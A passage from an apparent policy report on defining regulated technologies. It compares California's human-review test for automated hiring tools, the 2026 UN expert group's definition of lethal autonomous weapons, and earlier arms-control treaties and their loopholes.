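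The CPPA also removed every reference to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were AI. The agency correctly replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the test, whatever it is called. Adding a human reviewer would be a more effective way for a company to avoid the rules.

To prevent token reviews, the final rules require the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, to analyse it along with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A company that meets these conditions avoids the automated-decision duties without having to show that its reviewers ever catch a mistake. The duties apply from January 1, 2027.

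### The case for a narrow test

Employers have good reasons to want a limit on what the test covers. If it covered anything that "assists" a decision, it would include search tools, email filters and the spreadsheets that troubled New York City's task force. Gothamist's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools* reports that companies were still confused about which tools qualified, even under the city's narrow rule. An employer that can't tell whether it is covered may pay for an unnecessary audit or give up a useful tool.

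Applicants may not benefit if employers give up the tool. One commenter on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the New York City department's page about its rule, described a recruiter who spends ten seconds on a résumé and decides by instinct. Nobody audits that recruiter. If the law raises the cost of using software but not of deciding by instinct, some employers may switch to a method that is just as biased and harder to examine.

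The objection about minor tools is weaker. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) contrasts the new law with one that treats "every AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. But the 2024 act had already exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers unless they were a substantial factor in a decision. New York City's statute also gives junk email filters and spreadsheets as examples of tools it does not cover, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm explain in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023). A list like this can exclude harmless tools without excluding every tool whose score counts for slightly less than an interview.

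Exclusions can also be too broad. A program that only summarizes résumés may leave out the one job that qualified an applicant, which settles the outcome even though a recruiter makes the decision.

### When a person only signs off

Substitution is unusually easy under a human-involvement test. A company can get outside California's rules by keeping the same software and assigning someone to approve its output, whereas a developer has to train a different model to get below a compute threshold.

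Reviewing each decision properly takes a person time. NYU Langone Health told New York City that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Spending five minutes on each application would take about 30,700 hours, a year's full-time work for roughly 15 people. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of an automated system. At that speed, one person could approve or reject all of NYU Langone's applications in about 123 hours.

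Reviewers may follow an AI system's recommendation even when they take their time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified applicants of different races for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI system favored one group, they chose applicants from that group up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not recruiters filling real jobs, so the exact figure may not apply in a workplace.

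Professionals did little better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which asked 1,400 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Human oversight can look even weaker in records of real decisions. Starting in 2014, job centers in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases.

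A good tool should need few corrections, so a low override rate does not prove that human review is a formality. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 50 at random will catch two or three of the mistakes on average, while one who overrides 30 may catch 30. A regulator would learn more from adding files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers notice than from the override rate.

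Courts can also apply limits on automated decisions when a person gives the final approval. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

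Colorado's new law makes human review a duty instead of using it to define which tools are covered. Someone rejected with the help of a covered tool can ask for "meaningful human review" by a person who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". If the reviewer only signs off on the tool's output, the company breaches this duty and the law still applies to it. But the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with hundreds of thousands of applications will probably argue that reviewing each rejection carefully is not commercially reasonable.

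## Defining autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Like laws on hiring software, a treaty on autonomous weapons needs a human-involvement test, because armies have for decades used missiles that steer themselves and few governments want to restrict all of them. Diplomats have worked on this problem in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Eleven weeks later, the convention's 128 states parties, which decide by consensus, could not agree to negotiate a treaty that would use it.

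### Four earlier definitions

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually refer to two functions, selecting a target (determining which person or object to attack) and engaging it (firing or striking). According to *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the predominant view is that an autonomous weapon can do both without further human input once someone has activated it.

The US Department of Defense took this approach in Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in 2023. The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if the crew picks out a ship before firing, and autonomous if it flies to an area and attacks any enemy ship it finds there. The department could accept a broad definition because the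 directive does not ban any weapons. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but they can approve them. Scharre (2023), an annotated version of the revised directive, notes that one addition set up the "bureaucratic machinery" for these reviews.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition for a different purpose. It counts as autonomous any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, because its sensors trigger a strike when something fits a general profile. The definition covers landmines and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and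 restricting the rest, so it needs a definition that includes everything it may want to restrict.

British military doctrine used a much narrower definition in 2011 and again in 2017. An autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and work out for itself how to achieve its commander's aims. No such weapon existed, so the government could say that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any while it developed drones and missiles that other definitions might cover. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, and Britain has since stopped using it.

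China's definition was narrower still. In a working paper of April 2018, it listed five traits of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

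Few existing weapons, if any, have all five characteristics. Commanders do not want a weapon they cannot switch off, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. In the same month, China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. Under its own definition, such a ban would have required China to give up almost nothing, so it would have been shallow by the measure that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom apply to treaties, however strict its wording. Britain and China protected their weapons programs by keeping the definition narrow, while the United States did so by keeping the duties light.

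### From "select" to "identify, select and engage"

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) a new mandate to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft treaty-like provisions without deciding whether they would become a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a single draft, the "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

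In the early drafts, a system could qualify by either identifying or selecting a target and then engaging it. In den Bosch dropped "identify" in May 2025, which brought the wording close to the US directive's. He restored it that December, but as an additional requirement instead of an alternative to "select". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* requires a system to "identify, select, and engage a target".

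The extra condition matters when a person and a machine share the targeting. Suppose an analyst marks twenty vehicles on a screen as enemy trucks, and a drone then decides which of them to hit. The drone selects and engages targets that the analyst identified. The May wording would cover the drone, but its manufacturer could argue that the December wording does not.

Machine-made transcripts from the United Nations (2026) record the debate at the group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026. Norway said that accepting three cumulative conditions had been "a big concession". South Africa wanted the definition also to require that a system can "positively identify" its target, which it hoped would add certainty. Norway replied that weapons unable to do this are more worrying, so the definition should cover such weapons. Putting a desirable quality into a definition exempts products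 that lack it, as with Schuett's self-driving car, which stops counting as AI if it fails to recognise pedestrians.

The December draft also specified that a system still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets. By June 2026, the paragraph had a second sentence excluding any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the June version "a marked step back".

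### "Lethal", "designed to" and "functionally integrated"

The United States, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force or death. Russia argued that without this the definition would cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, which went beyond the group's mandate. It first proposed adding "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until someone had fired it. Panama asked about a civilian who loses a limb in an attack and survives. The laws of war do not define lethal force, so delegates had no existing rule to settle the question. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Brazil suggested "physical force" instead and Switzerland suggested "force".

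China, Israel and India preferred a test based on what a weapon is designed to do. China gave the example of a device for lighting up a battlefield or marking targets, which might accidentally hit and kill someone. It proposed covering only systems that are "designed primarily to cause death to persons". In den Bosch responded with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which engineers built to shoot down aircraft but soldiers found very effective against tanks. Norway added that intentions are hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill people. A design test would therefore have covered little except anti-personnel weapons. It would also have let manufacturers influence whether a product was covered by how they described it, a problem the EU AI Act has with intended uses.

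The phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to settle which equipment belongs to the weapon. A drone may carry a camera and explosives, or it may receive its target from a radar and a computer many kilometres away. Russia wanted the definition to cover both arrangements. Israel feared that the phrase would also cover sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said had the same meaning and was less likely to confuse delegations.

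The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Sari reads "functionally integrated" as excluding the station, whereas a station and a battery could be said to operate together. In a large network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, and the combination can change with each attack. Armies might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. If Sari is right, negotiators reached agreement here by widening the definition, perhaps without intending to.

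### Paragraph 25

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The definition in paragraph 25 begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

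A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read several understandings into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the loss of life. A weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and he noted that the group had considered proposals based on them but had not adopted them. A drone that can kill is therefore covered even when its operator uses it to destroy an empty truck. A device that catches other drones in a net probably is not covered, because it cannot kill anyone while operating.

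In den Bosch's other main understanding concerned the words "specific group of targets" in the exclusion. Pakistan had pointed out that soldiers usually define a group by its characteristics. If "enemy tanks" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would exempt almost every weapon that the rest of the paragraph covers. The ICRC and several governments asked for "group of specific targets" instead. In den Bosch kept his wording, but stated that it means a grouping that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation.

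Suppose a commander watches a column of twelve tanks through a drone's camera and sends munitions to destroy it. The munitions fall outside the definition because the commander chose the group of targets. They would fall inside it if the commander instead sent them to destroy any tanks they found in a valley. The case is harder if three more tanks join the column before the munitions arrive, because nobody chose those three and the munitions may be unable to distinguish them from the original twelve.

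These understandings make the definition wider than some governments wanted, but they are the Chair's explanation of paragraph 25, not part of its text. A government that dislikes them could reopen the question in a later negotiation. Paragraph 25(c) makes this easier because it allows states to modify the characterization and to include or exclude particular systems.

The capability test and the exclusion are also in tension, because a weapon's capabilities stay the same from one mission to the next, while the exclusion depends on what its operators do. The same munition could be a lethal autonomous weapon when it searches for any tank, but not when a soldier gives it a particular one. This is not a problem for a rule about how soldiers use weapons. A rule about who may build or buy them would need to classify weapons differently, because the manufacturer cannot know how a customer will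 use them.

### How a chosen target goes out of date

Brazil's main concern on 31 August was how much time could pass between the operator's decision and the strike. Governments had added the exclusion to protect fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves to a target after launch. Most reach it quickly, so the situation the operator judged has little time to change. But a loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits in the air before it strikes, can search for a chosen target for hours, and Brazil said some could do so for days.

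Ireland said that the exclusion "creates a loophole", because the operator's assessment degrades as the weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. Suppose a soldier fires a missile at a truck that can travel at 36 kilometres an hour. If the missile arrives one minute later, the truck can have moved at most 600 metres. If a munition takes six hours to reach it, the truck could be 216 kilometres away, parked beside a hospital or carrying different people. The munition would still strike the target a human chose, but in circumstances that no human has assessed.

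Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". That afternoon, a revised draft by In den Bosch used "the moment of engagement". Singapore replied that nobody can fix exactly when an ordinary missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. Türkiye explained that people would now have to determine both the target and the timing, so loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons that had qualified for the exclusion would lose it. India preferred to address timing in the part of the text that limits how armies use these weapons.

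The objection to "moment" is convincing, but it applies only to timing, and Brazil had asked about circumstances as well. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement", and Brazil agreed that circumstances were the more important half of its proposal. The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", arguing that planners can consider timing without knowing the exact second of impact. Bangladesh pointed out that a commander could satisfy any condition about time by authorizing a strike at some point within a long period. When the meeting ended, in den Bosch was still weighing the British and American versions. In the understandings he read out four days later, he said who must determine the targets but did not mention timing or circumstances.

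Norway questioned whether the definition had to exclude fire-and-forget weapons. It argued that a definition imposes no duties, and that a missile that hits its chosen target within a minute would easily comply with any sensible rule on human control. The same reasoning supports the broad definition in the EU AI Act, which limits the heavy duties to uses on a separate high-risk list. But the Geneva text had no binding duties yet, so a government with thousands of missiles had to guess what duties later negotiators would attach to the definition.

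### Applying the definition

The table applies the US directive, China's 2018 list and paragraph 25 to a few cases.

| Weapon or software | US directive | China, 2018 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Outside | Covered |
| The same munition, sent against one chosen radar | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside, unless a condition on time or circumstances applies |
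| Guided missile fired at a chosen truck | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
| Software that recommends targets to a person | Outside | Outside | Normally outside |

Israel's Harpy, which armies have used since the 1990s, belongs in the first row. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles until it detects a signal that matches its stored data, then dives into the source. The Harpy selects the individual radar within the area and target category that people chose, and the explosion can kill the radar's crew. Pakistan called a munition of this kind "the paradigm case", and in den Bosch's understandings place it clearly inside the definition. The Harpy is outside China's list for several reasons, the simplest being that it does not learn.

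A guided missile fired at a truck is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions, because a person chose the target. Its legal category stays the same even if its seeker locks onto the wrong truck.

Decision-support software raises a more serious problem. It combines phone records, images and other data to suggest whom or what to attack. An officer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and a pilot or gun crew carries out the strike. Australia said on 31 August that the group did not aim to cover systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. Software that advises a human is even further outside the definition, because the officer's approval is a human intervention.

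Paragraph 25 does not specify how careful that intervention has to be, whereas California's privacy rules require a human reviewer to understand the software's output and analyse other information. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, the software strongly influenced who died, yet a treaty based on paragraph 25 would not apply to it. The EU AI Act would not apply either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

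The same software could come within the definition if an army connected it to weapons. For example, it might send its recommendations to armed drones, with an officer required to press a button before each attack. If the system also had a mode in which the drones attacked without the button press, it would be capable of acting without human intervention. On the Chair's reading, an officer's presence on a particular day would not remove that capability, although the officer's choice of a specific target could still trigger the exclusion. An employer can escape the definition in California's rules by adding a person who only signs off. The capability test makes this harder, but not for software that never had an automatic mode.

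The laws of war apply to all these systems, whether or not paragraph 25 covers them, as France and the Chair both stressed. Commanders must still direct attacks only at lawful targets and take precautions to protect civilians. The uncovered systems are exempt only from any additional duties, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search or a requirement that someone can switch it off.

### What the agreed text leaves out

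Governments also reached consensus by removing or omitting provisions from the rest of the report. On 3 September in den Bosch deleted the former paragraph 34, which Austria said had dealt with manufacture, among other matters. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some governments refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it. Armenia would also have liked the text to address transfers of these weapons, including the risk that they reach someone other than the intended buyer.

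The group also gave up a limit that the ICRC has recommended, which would have confined autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a school becomes a lawful target only if soldiers use it, for instance as a barracks. A sensor is more likely to recognise a tank than to detect what is happening inside a school. The limit would have been useful, though it would not have made these weapons safe. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that knowing rocket launchers are military by nature does not establish that the object on a sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

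The draft's largest omission is a ban on weapons that target people. Sri Lanka asked for an unconditional ban on 31 August, and the Holy See wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that the draft would be "a bare minimum" even if states made it binding. The governments that wanted a ban could not get consensus for it. The definition did not prevent one, since paragraph 25 covers anti-personnel weapons.

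These omissions weaken the report's requirements but do not reduce the range of weapons it covers. The definition in the final text is far wider than China's 2018 list and in some respects wider than the June draft. A government that compared only the definitions would miss how little the report requires of the weapons it covers.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to give the expert group a mandate to negotiate. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the September report did not reflect all of the group's progress, but called the report a sufficient foundation.

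*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries from different regions had suggested 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

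Support continued to grow during the conference. The ICRC's statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members would be 86, so a vote might well have succeeded, although some of the 98 may not be members.

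The conference, which decides by consensus, gave no mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler (2026) calls the outcome a "minimal consensus" in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), governments decided on 20 November that the experts would go on drafting rules until 2028. Governments left the experts to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding. The experts also work by consensus, so a government that opposes a treaty will be able to block that recommendation too.

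Russia and the United States had opposed new binding rules before the conference, arguing that existing law is enough. On 4 September, Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

### Whether the definition was the main obstacle

The order of events suggests that the lack of an agreed definition was not what prevented a treaty. Governments settled the definition in September and still refused to negotiate a treaty in November. In a single speech, Türkiye said it could join the consensus on the report and rejected a treaty. Many supporters of a treaty had never considered a finished definition necessary. In September 2025, a year before paragraph 25 was final, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the following September, Automated Decision Research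 counted more than 70 countries that held this view.

A narrower definition would probably not have changed the result. The United States and Russia objected to any new binding treaty on these weapons, so covering fewer of them would not have met the objection. In the formula from earlier in the report, narrowing the text further would have reduced its coverage, B, and barely changed its chance of adoption, P. China is the state most likely to have been persuaded, because in 2018 it tied its support for a ban to a very narrow definition, but its agreement alone would not have produced consensus.

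The agreement on paragraph 25 may also be weaker than it looks. Türkiye accepted the paragraph as "descriptive", on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. Pakistan reminded the group that a characterization "does not by itself prohibit anything". Governments could accept ambiguous wording on those terms, and Norway described the relation between the inclusion and the exclusion as "constructive ambiguity". If the experts now attach binding limits to the definition, each government will have to work out which of its weapons they affect. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations.

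The definition took up a lot of time. The group had about 30 hours of meetings left when its final session began, and it spent the whole first day on paragraph 25. Cuba warned that characterizing the weapons should not become an end in itself or a way to avoid negotiating a treaty. A government that opposes a treaty and one that sincerely worries its missiles would be covered both have reason to keep asking for a more precise definition, and it is hard to tell them apart from their proposals alone.

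Norway preferred to begin with a broad definition because negotiators could narrow it once they knew what duties it would carry. It also warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". Supporters of a treaty can test this approach in the expert group until 2028, or they can negotiate elsewhere without the governments that object, as the states that banned cluster munitions did after the CCW failed to act.

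## What earlier arms treaties and export controls show

Before the CCW's members took up autonomous weapons, they failed to agree on cluster munitions. These are bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions do not explode on landing and can kill people decades later. Governments negotiated over cluster munitions in two forums and wrote two very different definitions, whose results can be compared.

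### Two definitions of a cluster munition

When the CCW made little progress, Norway started separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process. According to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, the United States responded in 2007 by reversing its position and calling for the CCW to negotiate its own agreement.

The Oslo process finished first, in May 2008. Article 2 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* covers any munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts munitions that release smoke or flares and those built only for air defence. It also exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions:

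- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell falls outside the ban. It carries two submunitions, which search for armoured vehicles as they descend. The American CBU-97 bomb also carries submunitions that search for vehicles, but it has ten, and the exemption allows at most nine.

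Two US senators called such limits "arbitrary" and "unscientific", according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*. The US government preferred to exempt any munition whose submunitions have a failure rate of 1 percent or less. That standard seems more closely tied to the harm, but it doesn't account for how many submunitions land. A full load of twelve American M26 rockets scatters 7,728 of them, so a 1 percent failure rate would leave about 77 unexploded. Twelve SMArt shells release only 24, so even a 10 percent failure rate would leave two or three.

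Failure rates are also hard to verify. Researchers who examined the Israeli M85 submunition after the 2006 war in Lebanon found that about 10 percent had failed, although tests had suggested about 1 percent. The number of submunitions in a shell is a cruder criterion, but it was the better one because an inspector can count them before the shell is used.

### The CCW's narrower draft

In 2010 the chair of the CCW talks proposed a ban on cluster munitions made before 1980. The final draft, of November 2011, kept this ban and restricted newer munitions. States could keep using newer munitions indefinitely if the weapons had a failure rate below 1 percent or a single safeguard, such as a self-destruction mechanism. They could use the rest for up to 12 years after ratifying.

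Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the draft in a press briefing, *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011). He said that states outside the Oslo convention held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stockpiles. The draft's ban on older munitions would have covered more than 2 million American ones, about a third of the US stock, and more than a third of Ukraine's. If it had covered about a third of the stocks in every state outside the convention, it would have banned almost 30 percent of the world's stocks, roughly two to three times as much as the Oslo members held.

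Human Rights Watch (2011) replied that most of these munitions were at or near the end of their shelf life, so armies would have to destroy them anyway. If armies would have destroyed four-fifths of them without a treaty, the draft itself would have removed only about 6 percent of world stocks. That would have made it a shallow agreement by the measure of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

The United States also had its own policy to stop using, after 2018, cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent. This made the draft look unnecessary, but the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. The draft's 12-year delay might still have allowed these transfers, but a government can abandon its own policy more easily than a treaty. An agreement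 that only records what states already plan to do therefore has some value if their plans later change.

More than 50 of the CCW's 114 members opposed the draft on the last day, most of them states that had joined or signed the Oslo convention. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian official, objected that the draft asked Oslo members to give a "seal of approval for continued use". Germany and Australia, however, were willing to work with the text, and Ireland had accepted an earlier version as a basis for negotiation, according to a United Nations record. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the draft at least tacit support, although India and Pakistan had reservations.

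Narrowing the definition in this case lost the votes of states that already had a broader treaty and feared a weaker one would undermine it, although narrowing normally wins over parties that would otherwise object. In the report's earlier formula, the narrower text lowered B without raising P enough for a forum that works by consensus.

### What the Oslo ban achieved

The convention has 112 members, of which 42 have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Mines Action Canada (2026) puts the total destroyed at 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Koh had predicted that the 1980 rule would eliminate more American munitions than the convention had banned for all its members combined. The total destroyed under the convention now exceeds his figure of 100 million American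 submunitions, but not his figure of 2 million munitions.

No member of the convention is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining. Outside the convention, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, including at least 927 in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, and unexploded remnants caused the other 117.

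The definition covers most of the weapons involved, but the convention does not bind the states that use them. A narrower text might have bound some of these states, but its limits would not necessarily have taken effect in time. If Russia had ratified the CCW draft in 2012 and used the full delay it allowed, it could have kept using any cluster munition made after 1980 until 2024, two years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

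The ban also put pressure on states that never joined, though that pressure has weakened. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 138 states, including 25 outside the convention, supported it in a UN vote in December 2025. The United States voted against it for the first time, joining Russia.

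Lithuania became the first member to leave the convention, on 6 March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned its decision. The president's office had argued that the ban limited the country's defences and weakened deterrence, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. The convention has no lighter duties for a state that borders Russia and feels threatened, so Lithuania had to obey the whole ban or leave. A treaty with a broad definition and strict duties may lose members years after they join, when the danger of war rises.

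### Battleships and ten-thousand-ton cruisers

The Oslo convention's main gap is in its membership. By contrast, all the leading naval powers joined the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but its strictest limits covered only some of their ships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to stop an expensive race to build battleships. They defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches.

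The Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the replacement tonnage of capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but each navy could build as many as it liked.

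Navies soon began building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The upper limit became a design target because a smaller cruiser would have been at a disadvantage against one built to the limit. According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, this was a particular problem for Britain, which wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire and could not afford that many large ones.

The United States tried at Washington to extend the limits on total tonnage to other kinds of ship, but failed, so a wider definition might have prevented any agreement. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) describes how negotiators failed again in Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. The London treaty divided cruisers into "heavy" and "light" classes and limited the total tonnage of each for the United States, Britain and Japan.

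Japan found ways around both treaties. The Washington treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships over 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to be smaller and therefore exempt. The London treaty later removed that minimum. It also counted a cruiser as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches. Japan built each *Mogami*-class cruiser with fifteen guns of exactly that size, then replaced them with ten 8-inch guns after leaving the treaty system, which expired at the end of 1936.

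The Washington treaty was not a failure despite the shift to cruisers. Fanning credits it with slowing the race to build capital ships, and cruisers were much weaker substitutes for battleships. A cruiser's 8-inch shell weighed about an eighth as much as a battleship's 16-inch shell. The term s in the formula counts risk that moves outside a definition as being as dangerous as before, so when the substitute is less dangerous, as it was here, the formula makes a narrow definition look worse than it is.

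### Launchers and warheads

Downs and colleagues call one of the 1972 SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union shallow. It limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target.

The United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads. This raised the number of warheads from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union began fielding multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, some of which carried up to ten warheads.

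Negotiators counted launchers partly because satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was also ahead in multiple-warhead technology and reluctant to give up its lead. The two governments could agree on launcher limits partly because the limits left out the weapons that the United States most wanted to keep and the Soviet Union wanted to develop.

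SALT I limited the number of launchers, which stopped being a fair guide to the number of warheads when missiles began to carry more than one. This describes the problem better than substitution, an explanation that is often given but is only partly right. The United States had begun deploying the multiple-warhead Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the agreement, so it did not adopt multiple warheads because of the limit. Training compute similarly became a poorer guide to a model's abilities once developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

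The START I treaty corrected the 1972 measure 19 years later, in 1991. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, limited the total, and let inspectors check missiles on site. Neither government would have accepted that much access in 1972.

### Any toxic chemical

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 members, avoids this problem by defining chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list or a measurement. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm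 people or animals.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a water company can lawfully store tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if an air force puts it in a bomb. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, found reasonable grounds to conclude that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Such use is covered even though chlorine was not on any of the convention's three lists of chemicals. The lists determine what members must routinely declare and what inspectors visit, and the convention states that they do not define chemical weapons.

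The clause proved useful for the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret during the Cold War. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. No Novichok was on the convention's lists at the time, but the agent already counted as a chemical weapon because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. Britain could therefore ask the OPCW to analyse samples without first persuading other members to amend the convention.

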